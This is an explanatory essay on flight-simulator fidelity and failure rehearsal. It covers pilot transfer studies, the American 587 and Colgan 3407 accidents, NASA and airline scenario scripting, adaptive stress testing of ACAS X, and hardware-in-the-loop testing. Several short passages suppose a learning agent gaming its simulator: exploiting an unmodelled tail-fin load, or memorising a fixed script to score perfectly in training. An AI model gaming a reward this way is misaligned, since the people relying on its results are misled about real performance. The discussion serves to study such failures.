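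Walker's *The Impact of Training Context on Performance in Simulator Based Aviation Training* tested a moving seat as a cheaper alternative. The seat made no significant difference in 13 of 18 cases, worsened performance in four and improved it in one. A better picture, however, helped with some part of every manoeuvre.

The critics have the better evidence on ordinary platforms and routine airline tasks, where any benefit to later performance appears small, though they have not shown that it is zero. If the 40 pilots in the 747 experiment were split evenly, a simple comparison of averages would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. No one has compared the two kinds of training in an actual airliner.

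### Why a cruder model can teach as much

In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues varied the accuracy of the aircraft model used for stall training. They divided 45 airline pilots into three groups and trained each group on a different model in a Boeing 737 simulator. The first group used the simulator's original model, which left out much of the rolling that can accompany a stall. The second used a model built from calculations, wind-tunnel data and a test pilot's advice. The third used a model that Boeing had fitted to hundreds of real stalls. All the pilots then took a check on the third model.

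The improvement in fidelity had little visible effect on what the pilots learned. The groups did not differ significantly in the instructor's ratings or in how often they stalled again. At high altitude, pilots who had trained on the original model noticed that the check felt different, but they still recovered well. The one clear difference in recovery time, 2.8 seconds at low altitude, was between the two improved models. With 15 pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the most accurate model.

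A simulator can therefore have high fidelity but poor transfer, or the reverse. All 45 pilots were qualified on some version of the 737, so they already knew how an aircraft responds to its controls. The researchers had also told them to recover by lowering the nose until the warning stopped and then leveling the wings, so they needed the simulator only for rehearsal. Povenmire and Roscoe's students had no flying experience, but they could understand an instructor and read a dial, and their lessons in the Cherokee would correct any false impression from the trainer.

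A learning agent that starts from random actions has none of this help. The 747 pilots seem to have started using a new sensation when the platform came on, but an agent's policy usually takes a fixed set of inputs, so it cannot do the same in flight without further training. The success of crude trainers with people is therefore weak evidence that a crude simulator will be enough for an agent.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

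Pilots can also learn a drill without learning when to use it. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) summarises a 2013 study in which Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies appeared as they do in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* reports that the emergencies were a stall, windshear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, and that surprise lengthened the pilots' response times.

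The same pilots flew both versions, so a difference in ability between groups cannot explain the result. Casner blamed drills in which people know "exactly what's coming and when". A pilot in such a drill never has to work out that an engine has failed, which a pilot must do first in a real emergency.

Schroeder and colleagues found much the same in their 737 pilots. Before the stall training, they asked each pilot to fly what they called a familiarisation approach, then added a 74-knot tailwind over five seconds. All 45 pilots recovered from the stall that followed, but only 10 followed the whole briefed procedure, and only 19 kept lowering the nose until the warning stopped. One pilot rolled to 90 degrees. Later, when the pilots had practised stalls and knew one was coming, the average pilot met the desired standard. Because they had both practised and expected the stall by then, the comparison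 cannot show how much of the earlier trouble came from surprise alone.

Newer studies try to separate the factors that make an emergency hard to handle. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* distinguishes surprise, which comes from a rare or hard-to-explain event, from startle, which comes from a sudden, loud or threatening one. Its simulator scenarios, including an engine failure, were meant to produce either reaction, both or neither. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* examines how trainees' performance and stress vary with the urgency of the event and their familiarity with the scenario. Such experiments can identify these factors, but they cannot show whether a different kind of practice would help.

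A 2018 Dutch simulator experiment tested a different kind of practice. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-engine propeller aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Unequal thrust makes this aircraft roll as well as turn its nose, and below about 80 knots the controls cannot keep it level with only one engine at high power. Adding power to save a slow approach can therefore roll it over.

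Both groups practised engine and rudder failures in 14 short runs. Ten pilots knew which failure was coming and repeated nearly identical runs. For the other ten, the experimenters mixed up the order, varied the timing, the wind and the side of the failure, and explained each problem only after the pilots had faced it once. The second group generally took longer to identify the failures, so an instructor who judged the two courses by performance during practice might have chosen the predictable one.

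In the final test, the right engine lost most of its power on take-off, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable-practice group lost control in the air, and three in that group had added power when the ailerons stopped working, which made the roll worse. The two groups did about equally well when surprised separately by a false airspeed reading, so varied practice had probably taught pilots something about unequal thrust, not just how to stay calm.

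The difference is large for such small groups. But the pilots had practised for only about half an hour and took the test in the same simulator soon afterwards, so nobody knows how long the advantage would last or whether it would carry over to a real aircraft.

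## Airline accidents and the limits of simulator validity

The crash of American Airlines Flight 587 is the main evidence that a simulator's errors can influence even experienced pilots, because its first officer (the co-pilot) had trained in a simulator that misrepresented both a danger and the aircraft's response to the controls. The 737 pilots who trained on a crude stall model still recovered well when they switched to a better one, which could suggest that experienced people ignore a simulator's errors and rely on what they know about real aircraft.

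### The rudder inputs on Flight 587

Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York on 12 November 2001 behind a Boeing 747. The wake turbulence, or swirling air, behind a large aircraft can roll another that flies through it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what followed in *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004). The A300 met the 747's wake twice, 15 seconds apart, with the first officer flying. At the second encounter, the A300 was already banked 23 degrees to the left, and the wake alone would have rolled it about 10 degrees further. A modest turn of the control wheel could have corrected that.

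The first officer turned the wheel hard to the right and pressed the right rudder pedal. For the next 6.5 seconds, he moved the rudder from side to side as far as it would go. A rudder turns the nose first, so the aircraft moves partly sideways through the air, and this sideslip then makes it roll. The roll can continue after the pilot reverses the rudder, so a pilot who tries to control roll with the pedals is always reacting late.

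The sideslip grew to between 11 and 12 degrees, and the tail fin broke off at about twice the limit load, which is the highest load that designers expect in service. The rules require a fin to withstand one and a half times the limit load, so this one was stronger than it had to be. All 260 people aboard and five on the ground died. The NTSB found that the aircraft would have steadied itself if the first officer had stopped pressing the pedals at any moment before the fin failed.

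### An exercise that switched off the controls

The first officer had taken American's Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program, a course on recovering from extreme attitudes. In one exercise, instructors told pilots they were taking off behind a heavy jet, and some specified a 747. The simulator rolled the aircraft about 10 degrees one way and then more than 90 degrees the other.

American Airlines wanted its pilots to practise recovering from a very steep bank, so the simulator software stopped them from correcting the roll too soon. It disabled the rudder and the wing surfaces that control roll until the bank reached 50 degrees or 10 seconds had passed, then restored them over 1.3 seconds. The pilots did not know this, and their instructors told them to react quickly.

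The exercise made wake turbulence look far more dangerous than it is for a large airliner. In reports of such encounters from 1988 to 1999, pilots of large aircraft usually estimated a bank of 30 degrees or less, and never more than 60. The exercise also made full wheel and full pedal seem to have little effect at first. In the real A300 at 240 knots, the effect was immediate and violent. The simulator could not reproduce the sideways forces, and its pedals moved farther than the real ones at that speed because the software modeled the control cables as too stretchy.

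The usual check, which compares the simulator with flight recordings, would not have exposed the disabled controls. American Airlines said that it had not changed the manufacturers' aerodynamic data and that the manoeuvres stayed within the range where the data were valid. The main error was in the scenario, which overrode a model that might have been adequate. The FAA had done its yearly evaluation of the airline's A300 simulator two months before the crash.

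The NTSB described the exercise as possible negative training, which it defines as training that makes people perform worse in real operations than no training would. This effect is hard to prove for one pilot because nobody knows how he would have reacted without the course. The NTSB concluded only that the exercise "could have caused" him to exaggerate the danger and develop the wrong control strategy.

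Investigators put six pilots through the exercise in 2002. On the first attempt, all six used full wheel and some rudder, as their briefing had encouraged. They then tried four set methods, from partial wheel without rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees for every method, so full rudder brought little benefit by this measure. The simulator's tail fin could not break, so a pilot who applied full rudder abruptly would have seen the aircraft recover with no sign of damage.

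### How much the Board blamed the training

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the loss of the fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs." It listed the design of the A300-600's rudder system and elements of American's course as contributing factors. The staff's draft had put the course first, but the Board reversed the order, with two of its five members voting against the change. According to FlightGlobal's *Accident investigation needs an atmosphere of calm to be effective*, the Board's chairman complained that all sides had lobbied the Board more than in any other investigation.

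Carol Carmody, one of the two dissenters, pointed out that the staff had found no unusual rudder use by the first officer before he took the course. In 1997, a captain saw him respond to a wake in a Boeing 727 with rapid, alternating full rudder. When questioned, the first officer insisted that the course had taught him this. He had attended the classroom part that March but did not fly the simulator part until November, so he may have got the idea from the lessons. Those lessons presented the rudder as the most effective way to control roll when the wing meets the air at a steep angle, although pilots were also told in a course video to apply it gently.

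Other pilots used the rudder in this way before the course existed. In a study of 33 upsets over six months in 1995, most of them due to wake turbulence, pilots used the rudder in 11.

Carmody also argued that the rudder system had caused no trouble in about 16 million hours "until the AAMP trained pilot flew it" (the AAMP was the course). Airbus's records make this hard to accept. In 1991, five years before American began developing the course, the fin of an Interflug A310 took more than one and a half times its limit load during repeated rudder movements. The older A300B2/B4, which had a different pedal design, had no comparable event in 9.8 million flight hours.

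The newer design also made it easy to mistake a large input for a small one. At 240 knots, the A300-600's pedal reached its stop after about 30 per cent of the movement available on the ground. The first officer may have thought he was using a third of the rudder's power when he was using all of it. The most likely explanation is that the course encouraged his existing tendency to overreact to wakes, in an aircraft that made overreaction unusually dangerous.

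Nobody can calculate from one accident how much the exercise raised or lowered the risk, because that requires knowing how many pilots met a wake and how they reacted. American employed 12,746 pilots in March 2002, and the course was part of its regular training. Many of them must have flown through wakes without damaging anything, but nobody counted them. The training may even have helped some pilots. One trainee captain used full rudder and aileron to recover a 737 from a wake, and he credited his unusual-attitude practice.

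### Colgan 3407 and the missing stall

The second accident involved something that simulators left out. On 12 February 2009, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop operating as Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed on its approach to Buffalo, New York. The crash killed 50 people, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2010). Before the crash, the stick shaker had activated, vibrating the control column to warn of an approaching stall. According to Defense Daily's *Crew Errors Led to Fatal Colgan Air Crash*, the captain should have pushed the column forward but pulled it back and stalled the aircraft.

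Airlines at the time trained their pilots in the approach to a stall, teaching them to recover at the first warning and lose as little height as possible. That makes sense before the wing stalls, but a fully stalled aircraft has to lower its nose and give up height to recover. A pilot trained to minimize height loss therefore has a reason to pull back on the controls when he should push forward. Colgan's training followed this practice and did not expose pilots to surprise or to a fully developed stall.

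Simulators of the period could not do much better, because their models were least reliable after the stall. A wing's lift is

L = ½ρV²S C_L(α),

where ρ is the density of the air, V the airspeed and S the wing's area. The lift coefficient C_L depends on the angle of attack α, the angle at which the wing meets the air. It rises with α up to the stall, when the air stops following the wing's upper surface, and then usually falls.

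Suppose, with invented numbers, that C_L rises by 0.1 per degree and reaches 1.5 at 15 degrees, where the flight data end. A simulator that continues the line gives 1.8 at 18 degrees. If the real wing's C_L has dropped to 1.2, the simulator produces 50 per cent too much lift. It also reverses the effect of the control, since pulling back further adds lift in the simulator but reduces it in the aircraft.

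Real stalls are also irregular. The air may separate from one wing first and roll the aircraft, the ailerons lose much of their effect, and two stalls from the same starting point can develop differently. Measuring this behavior requires deliberately stalling an airliner, which is risky, and the old training gave manufacturers little reason to do it. During the Flight 587 investigation, American Airlines said its simulators could not reproduce full stalls. Airbus's chief test pilot had already warned in 1997 against relying on training simulators near the limits of the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which an aircraft can fly.

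Colgan is weaker evidence than Flight 587 that simulator errors cause accidents. The stick shaker warns pilots before a stall, and existing simulators could already teach the correct response. Investigators thought the captain's inputs were consistent with startle and confusion, and that his history of training failures may have played a part. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) also lists fatigue and failures to monitor the instruments among its safety issues. Better stall simulation would have helped mainly in the last seconds, after the first mistake.

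### New rules for stalls and upsets

The accident still changed the training rules. The NTSB recommended practice in unexpected, fully developed stalls and minimum standards for the simulators used. It also wanted pilots to experience the stick pusher, which automatically moves the control column forward to prevent or end a stall. *Simulation Modeling Requirements for Loss-of-Control Accident Prevention of Turboprop Transport Aircraft* describes Public Law 111-216, which Congress passed in 2010, as a response to the crash. The law directed the FAA to require airline training in avoiding and recovering from stalls and upsets. The FAA did so in a November 2013 rule, which added full-stall training.

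In *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016), the FAA said that many simulators might not represent the aircraft adequately in the new training exercises. It cited Flight 587 and Colgan 3407 among the accidents to which poor simulation may have contributed. The rule amended Part 60, and after 12 March 2019 airlines could use a simulator for full stalls or upset recovery only if it had passed an additional evaluation. The FAA estimated that modifying existing simulators for the new training would cost $72.7 million.

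To qualify for full stalls, a simulator now needs an aerodynamic model that continues beyond the stall. Where flight data are lacking, the developer may use a "type representative" model, which must behave as that aircraft would be expected to but need not match a particular recorded stall. It might have to shake, drop a wing and respond sluggishly to the ailerons. A pilot with suitable stall experience then judges whether the result is convincing.

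This makes expert opinion most important where measurements are scarcest, but few pilots have fully stalled a large airliner. The experiment on 737 pilots is somewhat reassuring, although they all took their final check in a simulator. One of the experiment's models came from calculations, wind-tunnel data and a test pilot's advice, and pilots who trained on it generally did about as well as those who trained on Boeing's model of real stalls.

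The 2016 rule also requires the instructor's station to show when an upset exercise has gone outside the simulator's validity range. The display can plot angle of attack against sideslip, with a boundary around the combinations that data support and a moving point for the simulated aircraft. If the point crosses the boundary, the instructor knows that a recovery that worked in the simulator might fail in a real aircraft, and can tell the pilot before the pilot learns to rely on it.

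That display might not have exposed the problem with American's exercise. If the airline was right that the manoeuvres stayed within valid data, the point would have remained inside the boundary while the software disabled the controls. Separate provisions in the amended standards generally do not allow a simulator to weaken the controls to create an upset while the pilot is flying. They also require that the instructor be able to see the pilot's control inputs, including a rudder pedal pressed to its stop.

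### What a pilot could not try

Flight 587 makes it plausible that people learn from a simulator's errors when an exercise seems to reward the wrong response. But they learn from very few attempts. The first officer took the simulator part of the course four times in about three years. He could have picked up a mistaken idea about wakes in those sessions, but he could not have tested thousands of pedal sequences to find the one that benefited most from the simulated tail being unbreakable.

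If a simulator didn't model fin loads, a learning agent rewarded only for levelling the wings quickly could learn to use rudder reversals that would destroy a real aircraft. A slightly better score would be enough to teach it this, even without a fear of wake turbulence or a misleading briefing.

Before the crash, people had noticed problems with both the first officer's flying and American's training. The 727 captain told him to be gentler with the rudder. In May 1997, one of American's own managers wrote that some of the airline's teaching was "exceptionally dangerous" and that its simulators would probably give pilots false confidence. That August, Boeing, Airbus and the FAA jointly warned American that its course overemphasised the rudder, though they called the course excellent overall. American added warnings about the rudder to its training video but did not change the steep-bank exercise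 until after the crash.

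## Rehearsing failures in spaceflight and airline training

Pilots who flew American's wake exercise learned from its script as well as from the simulated aircraft. Whoever writes the script chooses which failures people practise and which responses seem to work. At NASA, a simulation supervisor does this job, leading a team of instructors and trying to expose weaknesses in the flight controllers, the crew and their procedures before launch.

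### How NASA scripts a failure

The supervisor starts with a decision that the team must be able to make, such as whether to abandon a landing. The instructors choose faults that will force this decision, and write a script that sets out when each fault will occur and how a good team should respond. They hide the script from the controllers and crew, who must recognise each fault for themselves.

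During the rehearsal, which NASA calls an integrated simulation, astronauts sit in a simulated spacecraft while the controllers watch its data at their consoles. *Introduction to Shuttle Mission Simulation* (Tsiao and Marena, 1983) describes the Shuttle simulator's part in it. The clock runs at normal speed, so a team that takes two minutes over a ten-second decision has to deal with the consequences of the delay. The instructors introduce the faults and listen to the controllers talk. At the debriefing, the controllers explain what they saw and why they acted as they did, and the supervisor tells them what had failed. A mistake may lead to more practice, or to a new procedure if the old one was at fault.

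I-Connect007's *Orion Simulations Help Engineers Evaluate Mission Operations for Crew* describes a small exercise for the Orion spacecraft, in which two astronauts and several controllers had to restart pumps and other equipment after part of the power system failed. ScienceBlog's *Marathon simulation readies shuttle team for return to space* describes a much larger, eight-day rehearsal before the Shuttle mission STS-114. It involved three NASA centres and the agency's headquarters, and was mainly meant to train the mission's managers.

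Instructors can take plenty of faults from written procedures, but controllers also need practice with problems that no procedure covers. Inventing those problems still relies more on skill than on a set method, so a rehearsal depends heavily on its author's imagination.

### The Apollo 11 alarm

On 5 July 1969, 11 days before the launch of Apollo 11, the simulation supervisor Richard Koos triggered a 1201 computer alarm during a simulated Moon landing. Steve Bales, the controller responsible for the guidance computer, could not work out what the alarm meant and called an abort. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*, Koos reprimanded Bales and the flight director, Gene Kranz, because the landing should have continued. The next day, he gave the team four more hours of training on program alarms.

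The alarm meant that the computer was overloaded and was dropping low-priority tasks, as Monash Lens' *Koos control* explains. Kranz told Bales and his younger colleague Jack Garman to go through every possible alarm and decide which ones required an abort. There were about 40, and Bales remembered that about 10 of them needed judgement, according to *Apollo 11*, an article reposted on a pilots' forum. Garman wrote out the list by hand, and for those 10 his notes advised continuing if the alarm did not happen too often and nothing else seemed wrong.

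On 20 July, 316 seconds into the real descent, Buzz Aldrin reported a 1202 alarm, and it came back 40 seconds later. The crew had not seen the alarm in training, according to *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms*, which quotes Garman's 2001 interview for NASA's oral history project. Garman recognised it from his list of alarms, Bales told Kranz to continue, and the crew landed.

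Koos had scripted an alarm for the rehearsal, but not the cause of the real alarms. The astronauts had left on a radar meant for finding the command module after an abort, and the computer ran out of space for new jobs. Discover's *Apollo 11's 1202 Alarm Explained* recounts that the computer's designers at MIT had tested it exhaustively and believed this could never happen during a mission. The rehearsal still helped because Garman's rule covered a whole class of alarms, whatever caused them. If it had covered only 1201, Bales would have had no rule to apply to 1202.

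This is unusually direct evidence for rehearsal, because Bales faced nearly the same problem twice in about two weeks and made the wrong decision only the first time. Garman might have recognised the alarm without the list, but he was also on the team on 5 July, and Bales still aborted. This is a single case, though, and much of the detail comes from the participants' memories.

### The parts of Apollo 13 that people had practised

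On 13 April 1970, an oxygen tank exploded in Apollo 13's service module on the way to the Moon. The command module soon lost its main oxygen supply and the fuel cells that produced its electricity. No simulation script had included the whole emergency. Jack Swigert, one of the three astronauts, later said the crew would have called it unrealistic if an instructor had given it to them in the simulator.

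Controllers had practised an important part of the Apollo 13 rescue before the flight. In a rehearsal for Apollo 10 the year before, instructors simulated a fuel cell failure near the Moon, and the controllers could not power up the lunar module in time to save the simulated crew. Specialists then worked out procedures for using the lunar module as a lifeboat. Apollo 9's astronauts had also fired the lunar module's engine while it was docked to the command module, which is how Apollo 13 corrected its course for home.

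Much of the rest was new. The lunar module could support two men for about two days but had to keep three alive for nearly four. Its air-cleaning canisters were round and the command module's were square, so engineers designed an adapter from plastic bags, cardboard and tape that let the crew use the square ones. Controllers wrote a new sequence for restarting the cold command module on very little battery power, and astronauts on the ground tried it in a simulator before the crew used it.

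The simulator therefore helped to reveal a missing procedure and later to check a new one. But the crew were also lucky that the tank exploded before the landing, because afterwards they would no longer have had a fully supplied lunar module to shelter in. Apollo 13 shows that people who understand a spacecraft can combine practised steps with invented ones if they have a few days and a large staff.

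### Engine failures and whole flights

Airlines have less freedom than NASA to invent failures, because they must train thousands of pilots to the same standard. Nearly all of them rehearse an engine failure on take-off. Before each take-off, the crew work out a decision speed, V₁. If an engine fails below V₁, they stop. Above it, there may not be enough runway left to stop, so they take off on the remaining engine.

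ICAO's *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (2013) puts handling exercises of this kind in a separate part of the session. The instructor coaches the pilots and can reset the simulator as soon as they have flown the critical part. This trains manual flying skills efficiently, but the pilots know that something is about to fail.

Line-oriented flight training simulates a whole flight in real time. The crew start with a flight plan and normal preparations, while the instructor plays air traffic control and the cabin crew. If an engine fails, they must deal with the failure and also choose an airport, divide up the work and tell the cabin what is happening. For flights used to assess a crew, ICAO recommends only one or two main problems, normally no interruptions, and malfunctions drawn only from the manufacturer's established list. Using this list is fair to the pilots, but it limits the assessment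 to failures that somebody has already thought of.

### Choosing scenarios from operational data

Airline training requirements were largely based on accidents in early jets, and regulators kept adding events until training became what ICAO calls a "tick box" exercise. Yet many accidents happened to aircraft that were working properly. Evidence-based training uses operational data to choose the scenarios and assesses general competencies, such as communication and workload management, instead of performance in individual events.

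For the 2013 programme, analysts used cockpit observations from about 10,000 ordinary flights, recorder data from more than 3 million, and reports of over 3,000 accidents and incidents between 1962 and 2010. Recorder data can show how often crews land hard but not why, while an observer in the cockpit may see the reason.

Experienced pilots also scored each threat from 1 to 5 for its likelihood, its severity for an untrained pilot and the benefit of training. ICAO kept a threat if it met any of these conditions:

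- The product of all three scores was above the median for that generation of aircraft, and the training benefit was at least 3.
- The product of likelihood and severity was above its own median.
- The training benefit was at least 4.

In a made-up example, an engine failure on take-off might score 1 for likelihood, 5 for severity and 5 for benefit, giving products of 25 and 5. An unstable approach, in which the aircraft is not settled at the right speed and on the right path, might score 4, 3 and 3, giving 36 and 12. If the medians were 30 and 8, the unstable approach would qualify under the first condition and the engine failure only under the last.

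That last condition keeps rare emergencies that training makes survivable in the training programme. Engine failures may cause few accidents because pilots practise them, so accident records alone could understate the danger. Scoring severity as if the pilot were untrained is a sensible correction, though it replaces a measurement with expert opinion.

ICAO's model programme gives each pilot 48 simulator hours over three years. Pilots cover the most important topics in every training module, typically every six months, and the least important at least once in the three years.

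Some of the findings contradict what crews usually practise. Robeck (2014), in *Evidence-Based Training*, reported that 4 per cent of observed approaches were unstable and that crews continued 97 per cent of those to a landing. In the rest, they flew a go-around, breaking off the approach and climbing away. Crews almost always flew go-arounds poorly. The need for one usually surprised them, and it rarely arose at the height they had planned for. ICAO therefore recommends practising go-arounds from various stages of the approach. These findings about go-arounds may rest on very few cases, however. The observers watched just over 9,000 flights, so the percentages imply only about 11 go-arounds after unstable approaches.

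ICAO also found that surprise caused crews substantial difficulty, as it did in the experiments on 747 and 737 pilots. ICAO advises programme designers to vary the type and timing of events, but not to leave the variation to individual instructors, because some pilots might then get a harder test than others.

*Data Report for Evidence-Based Training Amendment (2021)*, from the airline trade association IATA, compared the programme with data from 2010 to 2020. The new data largely supported the original priorities, but the report recommended some changes, including more frequent windshear training for the newest jets. This suggests that the programme covers the right threats, but not that it makes pilots better at handling them. ICAO replaced the 2013 manual with a new edition in April 2026.

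### Whether competencies carry over

Evidence-based training is a type of competency-based training, which three-quarters of national regulators now allow in some form, according to FlightGlobal's *FAA to study ‘competency-based’ pilot training methods*. Boeing's Mike Miller argues that a pilot who manages the workload well during an electrical or hydraulic failure should be able to do the same in an unforeseen failure. ICAO makes a narrower assumption. It groups malfunctions by the demands they place on the crew, such as immediate action or a complex procedure, and treats a crew that can handle one malfunction in a group as able to handle the others.

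The narrower assumption has better support. Bales's team applied a lesson from one alarm to a closely related one. In the Dutch experiment, varied practice with engine and rudder failures helped pilots handle a new failure of the same kind, but helped them little when the airspeed reading was false.

In *Supporting Enhancements in Pilot Competence Through Modification to ICAO Competency-Based Training*, a paper for ICAO's 2025 Assembly, the US government and the international pilots' federation (IFALPA) objected that the new training had undergone "no comparative trials against conventional training" and that instructors grade the competencies inconsistently. The FAA told FlightGlobal that it would begin its own review in 2026.

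Airlines could look for an effect of training in their own operational data, but those data are biased. Edward Sproul of the training company CAE warns in Halldale's *Beyond the Simulator* that safety reports depend on how willing people are to report, and that many cockpit observers are not fully qualified instructors. If reported errors fall after new training, pilots may be making fewer errors or reporting fewer.

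### Searching for failures with an optimiser

A program can also search for failures that scriptwriters haven't thought of. In adaptive stress testing, the system under test stays fixed while a learning agent controls its environment, including sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft. The agent gets a high score for causing a failure through a likely sequence of events.

Without the requirement that events be likely, the agent could simply make every sensor fail at once. If P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ) is the probability that the simulated world moves from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁, the search looks for the path that ends in failure and has the highest value of

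Σ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ).

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities ranks the paths in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. For example, a rare sensor fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000 might cause a collision by itself, while three ordinary disturbances, each with an independent probability of 1 in 20, might cause one if they coincide. The joint probability of the disturbances is 1 in 8,000, so the search ranks them above the fault. A person writing a script might well have chosen the sensor fault because it is easier to think of.

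*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The FAA was developing it to replace the existing system, TCAS, which would produce many more nuisance alerts as air traffic grew denser. The testers searched for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

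Controlling the simulator's models of sensors, aircraft and pilots separately would have been complicated, so the agent chose seeds, the starting values for the simulator's random number generators. The same seeds always produce the same events, so engineers can replay a collision exactly. An encounter without a near collision received an infinite penalty, so the agent could not score well by producing likely but harmless events.

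The testers ran searches with two aircraft and with three, and also compared ACAS X directly with TCAS. Such a comparison can reveal encounters where only the new system fails, which can happen even if it is safer on average. The testers gave their results to the ACAS X developers while the design could still change.

A directed search is most useful when failures are rare. If one encounter in a million ended in a near collision, random sampling would need about a million runs on average to find the first. But the most likely path to failure may account for only a small part of the total risk, since thousands of less likely paths may add up to more. The search is also limited to events that the model allows, so if the simulated pilots always obey ACAS X, it will miss collisions that happen when real pilots ignore the system.

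A search can also exploit simulator errors by finding a collision that could not happen in reality. This does less harm than a controller learning from the same error, because engineers can examine the collision, see that the model is wrong and discard the result. An error that makes the simulator too safe is worse, because it hides a real failure from both the search and the scriptwriter.

### Learning the script

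The famous rehearsals overstate how well people script failures. People remember Koos's alarm because a similar one occurred 15 days later. They have less reason to remember the many scripted faults that never happened in flight, or the rehearsals that left out a fault that later occurred. A fair estimate of how well people script failures would need records of all these rehearsals, including cases where practice led a crew to the wrong response.

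A fixed script works even less well for a learning agent, which may repeat it a million times. If the left engine always fails at 140 knots, the agent can learn to press the right pedal at that speed whether or not the engine has failed. It would then perform perfectly in training but swerve on its first normal take-off. Varying the speed and side of the failure removes this shortcut, but the agent can still rely on anything the variations share, such as the engine always failing completely rather than losing half its power.

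NASA's controllers went into each simulation without having seen its script. Engineers can give a learning agent a similar test by keeping some kinds of failure out of its training. If they then use the results to improve the agent, those failures become part of its training, and the next test needs new ones.

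## How control software is tested against a simulated vehicle

Before a flight computer controls a real aircraft, engineers run its software against a simulated aircraft, then replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages. The software might be a yaw damper, which measures how fast the nose is swinging from side to side and moves the rudder against the swing. The simplest yaw damper multiplies the rate of swing by a fixed number, the gain, to get a rudder angle. If the gain is too low, the swing takes a long time to die out, and if it is too high, the rudder overcorrects.

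### From equations to an aircraft

| Test | What becomes real | What stays simulated | Errors that can first appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | The control equations | Everything else | A badly chosen gain |
| Software in the loop | The program code, on an office computer | Flight computer, sensors, actuators, aircraft | Degrees where the equation needs radians |
| Processor in the loop | The type of processor that will fly | Sensors, actuators, aircraft | Calculations that finish late or round differently |
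| Hardware in the loop | The flight computer and its connections, sometimes sensors or actuators | The aircraft and any missing equipment | Reversed wires, wrong message formats, delays between units |
| Iron bird | Actuators, hydraulics and full-length cables | The air and the aircraft's motion | Sticking actuators, drops in hydraulic pressure |
| Ground test | The whole aircraft | Flight conditions | Electrical interference, vibration that reaches the sensors |
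| Flight test | The air and the motion | Only failures that the crew imitate | Wrong aerodynamic predictions |

Real projects often merge or skip stages. The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, was unstable without its flight computers, so its engineers had to find most problems before the first flight. According to *Systems integration test laboratory application experiences*, they first ran the control equations in a real-time simulation. They began formal verification later, when they added flight hardware.

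Engineers can reuse test cases from one stage to the next. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) describes doing this to save effort, because hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing is slow. The engineers replace the software link to the control model with an electrical link to the target computer, which then receives the same inputs. If the yaw damper passes as a model but fails on the rig, the fault is probably in the code, the computer or the wiring. However, reuse also carries forward any gaps in the tests. If nobody wrote a test with a gust during an engine failure, no later stage will include one.

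*Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) reports that developers of the VISORS space mission moved their navigation and control software to a flight-like processor and had it running a full simulated mission within a day. They had checked most changes in fast simulation, but still considered hardware tests necessary to validate the simulation itself.

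### Inside a hardware-in-the-loop rig

The plant model at the centre of a HIL rig simulates the aircraft in steps that might be one millisecond long. For the yaw damper, it uses the airspeed and rudder angle to calculate the force on the tail and then the aircraft's new yaw rate. A sensor emulator turns that rate into the signal a real gyroscope would send, ideally with the same noise, bias and delay. An electrical interface delivers the signal to the flight computer through the same connector the computer will use in the aircraft.

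The flight computer responds by sending a rudder command to either a simulated actuator or a real one. A real actuator on a bench moves too easily, because no air is pushing back on the rudder. Some rigs therefore have a loading system that applies the force the plant model calculates. Sensors measure how far the actuator has moved, and the plant model uses that position in its next step.

The simulator has to finish each step's calculations on time. If the aircraft model takes 3 milliseconds to compute a 1-millisecond step, the flight computer reads old data, and the rig adds a delay that the real aircraft does not have. Engineers therefore timestamp every message against a common clock so they can tell whether the flight computer or the simulator is slow.

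Even a good rig leaves some equipment out of the simulation. *Unified Simulation and Test Platform for Control Systems of Unmanned Vehicles* (2019) notes that HIL systems usually lack the computing power to simulate sensor chips, fast analogue circuits and the low-level software that runs them. Such a rig could test how the yaw damper responds to a wrong gyroscope reading, but it could not reveal the chip fault that would cause that reading.

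### How 50 milliseconds can cause an oscillation

A delay makes the yaw damper push too late, much as a slow simulator misleads a pilot. The lag in radians is the frequency multiplied by the delay. For a swing at 5 radians per second, a delay of 50 milliseconds produces a lag of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees. One full swing takes about 1.26 seconds, so the damper is late by 4 per cent of a cycle.

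Whether that matters depends on the phase margin. At some frequency, a disturbance that travels once round the loop, through the damper, the rudder and the aircraft, returns at its original size. If it also returns in step with the original disturbance, the swing never dies out. The phase margin is the extra lag at that frequency that would make it return in step.

If the yaw damper has a phase margin of 45 degrees at 5 radians per second, an unmodelled delay of 50 milliseconds reduces it to about 31 degrees, which is probably still acceptable. But if the sensor filter, the data link and the actuator each add 50 milliseconds, together they remove 43 degrees. A gust would then start a swing that lasts for many cycles, and another 10 milliseconds of delay would make the swing grow. Faster controllers are more sensitive to delay, since 50 milliseconds removes 29 degrees at 10 radians per second.

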